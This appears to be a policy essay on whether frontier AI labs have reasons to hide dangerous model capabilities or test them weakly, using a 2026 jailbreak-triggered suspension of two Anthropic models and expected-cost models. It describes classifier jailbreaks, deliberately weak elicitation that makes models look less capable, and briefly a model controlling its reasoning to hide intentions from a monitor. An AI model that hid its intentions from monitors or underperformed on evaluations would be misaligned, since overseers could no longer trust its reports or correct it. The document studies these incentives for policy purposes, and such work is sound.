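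The bill ties testing to nationalization but does not authorize seizure. Officials would draft options, and Congress would have to pass another law to act on them. Still, the results of mandatory tests could be used directly in a proposal to nationalize a lab, which gives the lab a reason to make its model look less capable than it is. The bill partly guards against this by having the government run its own tests, with expert attackers trying to get around each model's safeguards. A lab could not choose weak elicitation and report the low score, but it could still influence what the testers knew about how to get the model's best performance.

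Supporters see the program as a way to get better information about AI risks. Hawley's office complained that these risks were growing "unchecked and underreported" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a MIRI analyst, welcomed the program as a way for the government to keep up with the technology.

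Legisletter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced, when it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The European Union and China

The European Commission can remove a model from the European market but cannot take over the company that made it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts but receives no payment for lost sales. Ownership remains a matter for the member states, so France could in principle nationalize a French lab if it paid fair compensation. A lab that reports candidly to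 the Commission risks being fined and losing access to the European market.

China's government has less need to formally seize a lab. Developers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many AI services to the public, and the National Intelligence Law requires organizations to assist with intelligence work. Courts provide little independent check on these powers. The state also has unusual influence over some companies through small stakes. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors, an example of the gap between value and control that Porcaro describes.

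The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that whether either government goes as far as total control depends on how it perceives the risk and on sudden advances in the technology. The labs usually learn of such advances first, but in China an official who already sits on a lab's board may hear of one before the company reports it.

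## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, after Anthropic had warned officials and the public about their hacking abilities. This is the most relevant case so far for a lab worried about the consequences of disclosing dangerous capabilities. But the order came after another company told officials about a weakness in the safeguards, and did not follow directly from Anthropic's own warnings.

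### From a private preview to a public launch

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and described its abilities in a 244-page model card. This was the first model card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said it first needed safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and that it would test them on a less risky model.

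In the meantime Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms under a program called Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 software companies after consulting US security agencies. It next gave the government a list of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. Later it told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the Washington Post, this damaged officials' trust, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the next model came out. Some of the alarm was therefore about customers that Anthropic itself had disclosed to officials.

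On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic made the classifiers strict enough that they would also block many harmless requests.

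Anthropic was open about the limits of these safeguards. The technology news site VKTR reported that the company thought it probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards and unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. VKTR also reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one for Fable 5. Anthropic also began keeping customers' traffic for 30 days to help catch misuse.

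Anthropic says that US officials helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. The day after the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

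### Amazon's report and the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was a Glasswing partner. Within days of the launch, its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On June 11, Herrera and Nolan report, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials urged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

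The two sides disagree about the morning of June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide.

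### How a letter to one company became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends to tell a specific company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the bureau can send these letters confidentially. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a general rule would normally need. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they don't have to approve these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that Lutnick's letter had gone through no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

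The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the models anywhere or providing them to any "foreign person" in any location. That covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Citizens and lawful permanent residents were exempt, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. Because Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, the only safe way to comply was to block access for everyone.

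Lutnick may have intended that result. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick after reading the letter and pointed out that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The legal basis for all of this is doubtful. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers but never the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries,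 including China and Russia, to justify a limit on foreigners from every country.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework "facially plausible" and more plausible than the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

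### Two accounts of the danger

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. He did not describe the jailbreak. In a second letter, on June 26, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. Both letters dealt with who might obtain the models and left open how much harm the jailbreak could do. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing either to fix the problem or to pull the model.

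Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had turned up a few simple vulnerabilities, all already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But by then Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of those it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

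Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. Officials said they had run their own tests, but the letters contained no results. Anthropic has much better evidence than the government about what this bypass added to an attacker's capabilities.

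The government's wider worry was more reasonable. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and Amazon had found a gap in them within days. A minor jailbreak is weak evidence that a serious one will follow, but an official responsible for the security of banks might not want to wait for stronger evidence. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, rejected Anthropic's first round of fixes. Anthropic says that CAISI eventually judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

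### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published a draft after the models returned. The draft rates Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

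Four scores determine the rating. The first measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, and the second measures how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. The third measures how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and the fourth measures how easily an attacker could learn of it. Reviewers add up the scores to get a minimum rating, which they can raise. If the first score is zero, they stop there and rate the finding CJS-0.

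Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

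A shared scale could make reporting less risky for labs, because a lab that reported a CJS-1 would have reason to expect a repair rather than a recall. But the rating depends heavily on the first score, which is subject to the same elicitation problem. Whoever picks the comparison tools and decides how hard to push the jailbroken model can change that score substantially. The baseline also rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, so a jailbreak's severity rating can fall even though the harm it could do stays the same.

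### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by June 14. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick let a listed group of organizations use Mythos 5 again. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

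Lutnick attached three conditions, listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

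Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will provide staff to help test them. It will notify officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publishing them. It will also set aside computing power for government research.

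These terms give Anthropic reasons both to disclose information and to withhold it. Anything it discloses could become a reason to reimpose the controls, because "should circumstances change" has no stated limit. But if it withheld a serious jailbreak and officials heard about it from someone else, as they did in June, it would have broken its commitments and given them a clearer reason to reimpose the controls. Because officials have other sources, disclosure is probably safer for Anthropic now, at least for models that outsiders can use.

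### What another lab would learn

Staying silent about the model's abilities would not have protected Anthropic, because Amazon's researchers were testing a product on public sale and could have found the same bypass anyway. But Amazon could not have tested a model that Anthropic kept internal, so we can learn little from the episode about whether a lab could safely hide what such a model can do.

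Anthropic's openness did not protect it and may have made things worse. The company had published the model's dangerous abilities, invited officials to test the safeguards, told them about the launch in advance and admitted that jailbreaks would happen. Both models were suspended within a day of Jassy's call, while GPT-5.5, which could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, stayed on sale. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. A lab with a model close to that level could decide that it is better off if its tests place the model slightly below, and the easiest way to get that result is to make little effort to elicit the model's abilities.

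A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. By that account, the government punished Anthropic for how it responded to the finding, so another lab should engage with the government and offer a fix, and would gain nothing by testing less.

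Politics may also partly explain the order. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon contract, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. A lab on good terms with the White House might expect gentler treatment for the same flaw. One such order is not enough to judge how much weight each explanation deserves.

Predictions about how labs would react differed as well. The newsletter scenarica considered it most likely, at 35%, that labs would cut back voluntary safety disclosures to limit their exposure to regulators. It based this on incentives and cited no lab that had done so. In August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned the administration that unpredictable restrictions could lead developers to delay releases and customers to adopt Chinese models. They did not mention weaker testing or reporting, but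 they asked what chance a company would have to present technical evidence and appeal. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a bipartisan letter from four members of the House, had already asked in June whether Anthropic had been given the facts behind the order and a chance to fix the problem. A guaranteed period for repairs would make it less risky for any lab to learn of a flaw and admit it.

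Asked at the July hearing what would make the next lab come forward voluntarily, Kessler responded with a threat. He said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers skipped the government's voluntary review. If labs believe him, the June order made it riskier for them to stay silent as well as to speak up.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for about 20 companies that the government had approved. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House's science and technology policy office and its national cyber director's office had both asked for the staged release.

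In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had previewed the models' capabilities to the government as part of its "ongoing engagement" and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. It called the arrangement a short-term step and the strongest path to broader availability. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model".

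Others saw more compulsion in it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* concluded that the government had begun to control the launch of top models, and The Information described a "new normal" after the showdown with Anthropic. An unnamed source in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* says that Washington cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. If this is true, OpenAI had little freedom to refuse, whatever the request's formal status. But the claim that OpenAI showed officials the model because it feared Anthropic's fate is an inference, and the timing is partly evidence against it. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic took its models down.

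The government cleared the wider launch on July 7, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. Showing the model to officials had delayed the public release by 13 days, though some customers had access during that time. Anthropic had to withdraw a product already in use, and its public customers lost access for almost three weeks. If other labs expect to be treated as OpenAI was, they have only a modest reason to hide what a model can do, although neither company could have known in advance how long its restrictions would last.

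OpenAI also published at least one unwelcome result before the clearance. Its system card for GPT-5.6 reported that Sol, the most powerful version, was better than GPT-5.5 at controlling its written reasoning when told to, which could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. Sol still succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5, so publishing the result was only a mild test of OpenAI's candor.

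## When silence or weak testing pays

When a lab knows its model has crossed a capability threshold, the government may act on the lab's own report, or it may find out from somebody else. Fear of takeover or exclusion discourages reporting only if the lab expects more harm from reporting than from the risk of being found out. The short calculation below compares the two. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones, but it shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

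### The decision to report

Let L be the loss to the lab's owners from a takeover or exclusion, after subtracting any compensation, and let r be the chance that the government imposes one after a report. If the lab stays silent, q is the chance that officials find out anyway. They then impose a takeover or exclusion with probability s, and the lab also pays a penalty F for hiding what it knew. A lab that wants to keep its expected losses low reports if

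r·L ≤ q(s·L + F)

Suppose L is $100 billion, about 7% of the valuation Anthropic was seeking in November 2026. Let r be 5%, s 10%, q 30% and F zero. The expected cost of reporting is 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion. The expected cost of silence is 30% of 10% of $100 billion, or $3 billion. Silence therefore saves the lab an expected $2 billion, even though officials are twice as likely to act against a lab they catch as against one that comes forward.

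Any one of the changes in the table is enough to close that gap, and a slightly larger change makes reporting the better choice for the lab.

| Change from the starting values | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5bn | $3bn |
| Officials find out more often (q = 50%) | $5bn | $5bn |
| Officials treat reports more gently (r = 3%) | $3bn | $3bn |
| Officials treat discovered crossings more harshly (s ≈ 17%) | $5bn | $5bn |
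| The penalty for hiding rises (F ≈ $6.7bn) | $5bn | $5bn |

Actual fines are far below the amount in the last row. California's maximum for one violation would add $300,000 to the expected cost of silence, but the gap is $2 billion. The European Union's maximum for a lab with $10 billion in sales would add $90 million. That maximum is 3% of sales, so a lab would need sales of more than $220 billion to face a fine of $6.7 billion. F also includes the staff, customers and goodwill that a lab would lose if people learned it had hidden a danger. Legislatures don't set those losses, which could easily exceed the fines.

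The calculation leaves out timing, which mostly favors silence. A silent lab keeps selling its model until someone finds out. By then rivals may have models with the same capability, which would give officials less reason to single out the lab. But someone may also have used the capability to do harm by then, in which case s could be far above 10%.

### Why more fear can mean more reporting

When F is zero, L cancels out and the lab reports if r ≤ q·s. In the starting case, r is 5% and q·s is 3%, so the lab doesn't report, whether it has $10 billion or $1 trillion at stake. Founders who dread losing control make the same choice, because they face a 5% chance of losing it if they report and a 3% chance if they don't. Stronger dread gives them more reason not to report.

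Fear of takeover can therefore discourage or encourage reporting, depending on whether the lab associates takeover with reporting or with getting caught. If a new administration doubles both r and s, the gap in favor of silence doubles to $4 billion. If it doubles only s, silence costs $6 billion, more than reporting does, so the lab reports.

The size of the potential loss, L, matters once there is a real penalty for hiding. Suppose F is $1 billion and the other values stay the same. The penalty then adds $300 million to the cost of silence, which is enough to make a lab report if it has less than $15 billion at stake, but not if it has more. A fixed fine is therefore least effective on the labs with the most to lose. If r were 2%, below q·s, the lab would report at any value of L, and a larger L would give it more reason to report.

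The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models plausibly raised other labs' estimates of r. Jeffrey Kessler tried to raise s by threatening developers who skip voluntary review. The size of each effect is unknown.

Research on ordinary companies offers some support for the idea that a threat can prompt disclosure. In a theoretical analysis, *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) showed that firms facing the prospect of stricter disclosure rules voluntarily disclose more. But they usually disclose just enough to prevent the regulation, and each firm has some incentive to let the others do it. A lab in that position would publish safety reports but might leave out the result that most alarmed its staff.

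### What a report has to earn

Economists worked out nearly the same rule for ordinary offenders. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) considers someone who has caused harm and can either report it and pay a fine for sure or stay silent and risk a larger one. Suppose a firm has spilled a chemical, the fine if it stays silent and is caught is $10 million, and inspectors catch 30% of offenders. Silence costs the firm $3 million on average, so it reports if the fine for reporting is $3 million or less.

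Kaplow and Shavell advise the authority to set the lower fine at that figure or just under it. Firms then expect to pay about as much for a spill as before, so leniency doesn't encourage spills, and inspectors save the cost of investigating everyone who has come forward. In the starting case, this advice means the government should hold r to 3%.

A government may find that promise hard to make. A fine is a punishment, so the authority can reduce it to reward honesty. But takeover and exclusion are also ways of dealing with a danger, and a model that can help build a weapon is just as dangerous when its developer has been honest about it. If officials responded only to the danger, r and s would be equal. With no penalty for hiding, the lab would then report only if it was certain to be found out. For example, if r and s were both 5% and the chance of discovery was 30%, the penalty would have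 to be about $11.7 billion to make reporting worthwhile.

So a lab has reason to report only if doing so gets it better treatment than the danger alone would justify, or if it adds safeguards that reduce the danger before or soon after it reports. The unnamed source who blamed the June shutdown on Anthropic's response to Amazon's finding implied that the government rewards cooperation, which would put r below s. Other labs have only remarks like this one to help them judge whether it does.

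Kaplow and Shavell note that self-reporting also lets a cautious offender exchange a gamble for a known payment. For frontier labs, reporting is currently a gamble too, because nobody has told them in advance what the government will do with the information.

### What officials can read into silence

Officials need not wait for a leak if they can draw conclusions from a lab's silence. The classic argument for this is in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), which analyzes a seller who may withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them. Milgrom noted that the same analysis applies to a regulated firm and its regulator. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back, the buyer should assume the worst about what is missing, so the seller gains nothing by withholding and discloses everything. Sanford Grossman described the same effect that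 year, and economists call it unraveling.

Suppose five labs have tested their models and scored the danger at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Officials can't see the scores, but any lab can prove its own. If all five stay silent, officials assume the average, 50, so the labs with 10 and 30 gain by publishing. The three silent labs now average 70, so the lab with 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 80, so the lab with 70 publishes as well. Only the lab with 90 stays silent, and everyone can infer that its score is the highest.

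The argument fails when officials don't know who has tested. Suppose there are five more labs that have run no tests, their models also average 50, and officials can't tell them from the others. The labs that scored 10, 30 and 50 still publish. The labs that scored 70 and 90 stay silent, because the silent group of seven averages about 59 and both look safer in it than they would if they published.

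*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses this uncertainty to explain why managers withhold bad news that investors would want, such as a poor earnings forecast. Investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

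For frontier labs, this suggests that outsiders should know which tests a lab has run, even if they don't see the results. But a test can be more or less thorough, depending on how the lab elicits the model's capabilities. An official who knows that the imaginary lab ran its virology quiz still doesn't know whether it ran only the version that scored 48 or also the one that scored 66. The official would need to know how many attempts the lab allowed, how it prompted the model, and whether it removed the safeguards first.

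In the starting case, silence loses its advantage if officials act on suspicion against about 2.9% of the silent labs they have no evidence against. This would be a crude policy, because it would punish labs that have harmless models but no results to publish, although it would give those labs a reason to get results.

### The decision to test

Now take a lab that reports every crossing it finds. It has no secrets, but it can still choose how hard to look.

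Suppose there is a 40% chance that a lab's new model has crossed a threshold, and the lab's present tests would catch half of all crossings. The lab then has a 20% chance of finding and reporting one. More attempts per question, better prompting and more staff could raise the detection rate to 90%, and the chance of finding and reporting a crossing to 36%. Each reported crossing costs the lab $5 billion on the earlier assumptions, so better testing adds 16% of $5 billion, or $0.8 billion, to its expected losses, on top of the cost of the tests.

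This assumes that a crossing the lab misses never comes to light, which understates the cost of weak testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that developers and users often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use. If missed crossings surface with the same q and s as hidden ones, each costs $3 billion. Finding a crossing then costs only $2 billion more than missing it, and better testing adds $0.32 billion to the lab's cost.

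Officials might well forgive a lab more readily for honestly missing something than for concealing it. If s were 5% for an honest mistake, a missed crossing would cost $1.5 billion and better testing would add $0.56 billion. Forgiving honest mistakes therefore lowers the cost to a lab of not knowing that it has crossed a threshold, though such leniency seems fair.

Such a lab can test its models too little without anyone deciding to deceive. A manager who turns down a request for two more weeks of elicitation can cite the release date and the cost of computing, and may believe both reasons. The incentive only has to make those reasons a little more persuasive.

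### How a duty to report can reduce testing

A strict duty to report can create this problem in a lab that didn't have it before. Under the starting values and with no penalty, a lab that is willing to hide what it finds will hide every crossing. Each crossing costs it $3 billion whether its testers find it or not. Better testing therefore adds nothing to its expected losses, and the lab might as well find out what its model can do.

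Then the legislature raises the penalty for hiding to $10 billion. Silence now costs 30% of $20 billion, or $6 billion, and reporting still costs $5 billion, so the lab reports whatever it finds. But the penalty applies only to what the lab knows, so a crossing the lab misses still costs $3 billion. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 90% used to cost the lab nothing and now costs it $0.32 billion, so the penalty that stops the lab from under-reporting also gives it a reason to under-detect.

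*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that fewer companies test possibly dangerous products when they must disclose the results. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. A mandate removes the option to withhold, which makes testing less valuable to the company.

Letting companies keep bad test results secret can more than double what they gain from testing. Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and its maker earns $25 million if buyers know it is harmless, $1 million if they know it is dangerous, and $9 million if they know only the odds. If disclosure is mandatory, a company that tests earns $13 million on average, $4 million more than one that doesn't. If disclosure is voluntary and half of all companies test, buyers are more suspicious of silent companies because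 some are hiding bad results. With a standard straight-line demand curve, a silent company then earns about $5.4 million. A company that tests earns $25 million if it finds its product harmless and says so, or $5.4 million if it finds danger and stays silent, for an average of $15.2 million. That is $9.8 million more than a company that doesn't test earns.

Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies already have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more. The benefit they find in voluntary disclosure comes entirely from good news, since more companies test and those with safe products say so. That is much less useful for frontier models, where the government mainly needs the bad news. Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information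 Prior to Sale* (1994), favors mandatory disclosure more strongly. It concludes that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable, and that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on gathering information. Overspending on tests is a real cost for products like toasters, but a much smaller worry for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

Legal scholars found a related problem in the law on corporate crime. Under strict liability, a company answers for its employees' offenses however hard it tried to prevent them. A securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls will deter some fraud, but it will also collect evidence that is used to punish the firm for the fraud it fails to deter. If the second effect outweighs the first, the firm is better off without the recordings. Arlen (1994) named this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal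 Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997) extended the analysis to compare liability rules in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*.

The balance is probably worse for a frontier lab. Brokers commit less fraud when they know about the recordings, but planning to test a model for a capability doesn't remove it. Testing helps the lab only if the lab acts on the results, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release.

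Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to impose a high penalty on a company that failed to monitor, investigate or report, and a much lower one on a company that did all three. They would still keep some liability for the diligent company, because it should bear the cost of the harm its business causes. The remedy depends on courts being able to judge whether a company looked hard enough, which is difficult when AI developers are still working out what a thorough test is.

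The effect may be strongest when the penalty can end the company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, collapsed after a criminal conviction. Hamdani and Klement, two legal scholars, argue that such harsh penalties on a whole professional firm can discourage monitoring within it, though many people assume that the threat of collapse makes firms police themselves carefully. They also argue that civil fines may sometimes deter better. Takeover would also be a harsh penalty on the whole firm, although a lab would face it because of what its product can do, not because of a crime.

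Labs may also have reason to avoid written records. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), lawyers commonly advise companies in safety-critical fields not to document dangers in writing, and without a duty to keep records, companies have a perverse incentive to follow that advice. A lab could run a thorough test and discuss the result only in a meeting, so that it would know about a dangerous capability but an auditor would find no record of it.

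A government could require companies to test for dangers as well as report them. Polinsky and Shavell write that if it could perfectly control how much companies investigate, mandatory disclosure would not reduce testing and would clearly be the better rule. In practice, regulators know too little to do this. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and they don't require a test of how long the brake cables last. A maker can comply fully without learning whether the brakes work for a 220-pound rider.

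A testing rule for frontier models would have a similar gap and would become outdated much faster. If the rule required ten attempts per question, a lab that stopped at one would violate it, but a lab could still comply by running ten when it knew that a hundred would give a worse result. Even so, a minimum standard would help. In the calculation, a penalty of about $6.7 billion for inadequate testing would remove the reward for missing a crossing, just as the same penalty for hiding one removes the reward for silence. A minimum standard would also address Arnold and Llerena's concern about tying reporting duties to assessments that don't have to meet one.

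These arguments from incentives show that a rational lab with certain beliefs would test less or say less, but they don't show whether any lab holds those beliefs.

### Why a lab might report anyway

The strongest practical reason to expect labs to be honest is that secrets get out. Suppose each person at a lab who knows about a dangerous result has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If 35 people know, the chance of at least one leak is about 30%, the starting value of q. If 69 people know, it is 50%, and the lab no longer gains by staying silent. Evaluating a frontier model takes testers, engineers, managers, lawyers and often outside contractors, so 69 is a realistic number. Lab employees also move frequently between rival companies, and some joined because they worry about this kind of danger.

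Outsiders can raise q further once a model affects them. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 that set off the June shutdown. On July 16, as Arnold and Llerena recount, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had been responsible. Had OpenAI kept quiet, Hugging Face's investigators might still have traced the attack. A score on an internal test doesn't harm any outsiders who might investigate, so for a model that never leaves the lab, q depends almost entirely on employees. A lab can lower q by telling fewer of them, but that also leaves fewer people to fix the problem.

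The lab also bears some of the harm from an accident. In the starting case, silence saves $2 billion for each crossing. Reporting would cancel that saving if it brought in outside help that cut the chance of an accident that would cost the lab $100 billion by two percentage points. The same figure applies to testing when missed crossings surface later, because a lab that knows about a capability can guard against it. But a lab counts only its own losses. An epidemic could cost the world trillions of dollars, and no lab could pay for more than a fraction of that, so a lab has much less reason to be cautious than society does.

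Reporting a danger publicly can be good for business. OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". A bank that hears a model can find flaws nobody else has found may want to buy access to it. If the announcement brought in more than $2 billion of extra profit, it would close the gap in the starting case. This is plausible for cybersecurity, where the dangerous skill is also useful to customers, but probably few customers would pay more for a model because it could help a novice make nerve gas. A confidential report to a government office attracts no customers, and exclusion would take away those the lab hoped to win.

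Some researchers think disclosure is mostly in a developer's interest. Charnock and colleagues, writing about models that labs use internally, argue that developers who disclose more will earn more trust. They also argue that finding a worrying practice early lets a company fix it before it leads to an incident or an enforcement action. They cite Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened.

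These benefits are real, and labs have accepted outside testing partly to get them. The examples, however, concern flaws a company can repair. A lab can patch a hole in its classifier and look responsible, but if it learns that its model can design a pathogen, it may have no fix that satisfies the government. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries and confidential channels cannot remove the risk that regulators will find a lab's practices concerning.

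### Fear of rivals

Even without fear of the government, a lab may stay silent because a warning about what its model can do would reveal its progress to competitors. As an example of how quickly labs react, Ding cites OpenAI, which reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes a lab that has verifiable evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. A warning lets defenders reduce the danger, but it also suggests that the lab is ahead, so a rival may speed up its own research. The most advanced labs lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. In an illustrative case, advanced labs publish 18% of their dangerous findings, less advanced labs publish 28%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

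Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, even counting the faster race they cause, if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. The lab would not otherwise accept the drawbacks of warning. Rewarding labs for warnings weakens that guarantee. In Ding's illustrative case, a modest reward makes the world safer, but a large enough one prompts so many warnings, and so much racing, that the risk ends up higher than if no lab had warned.

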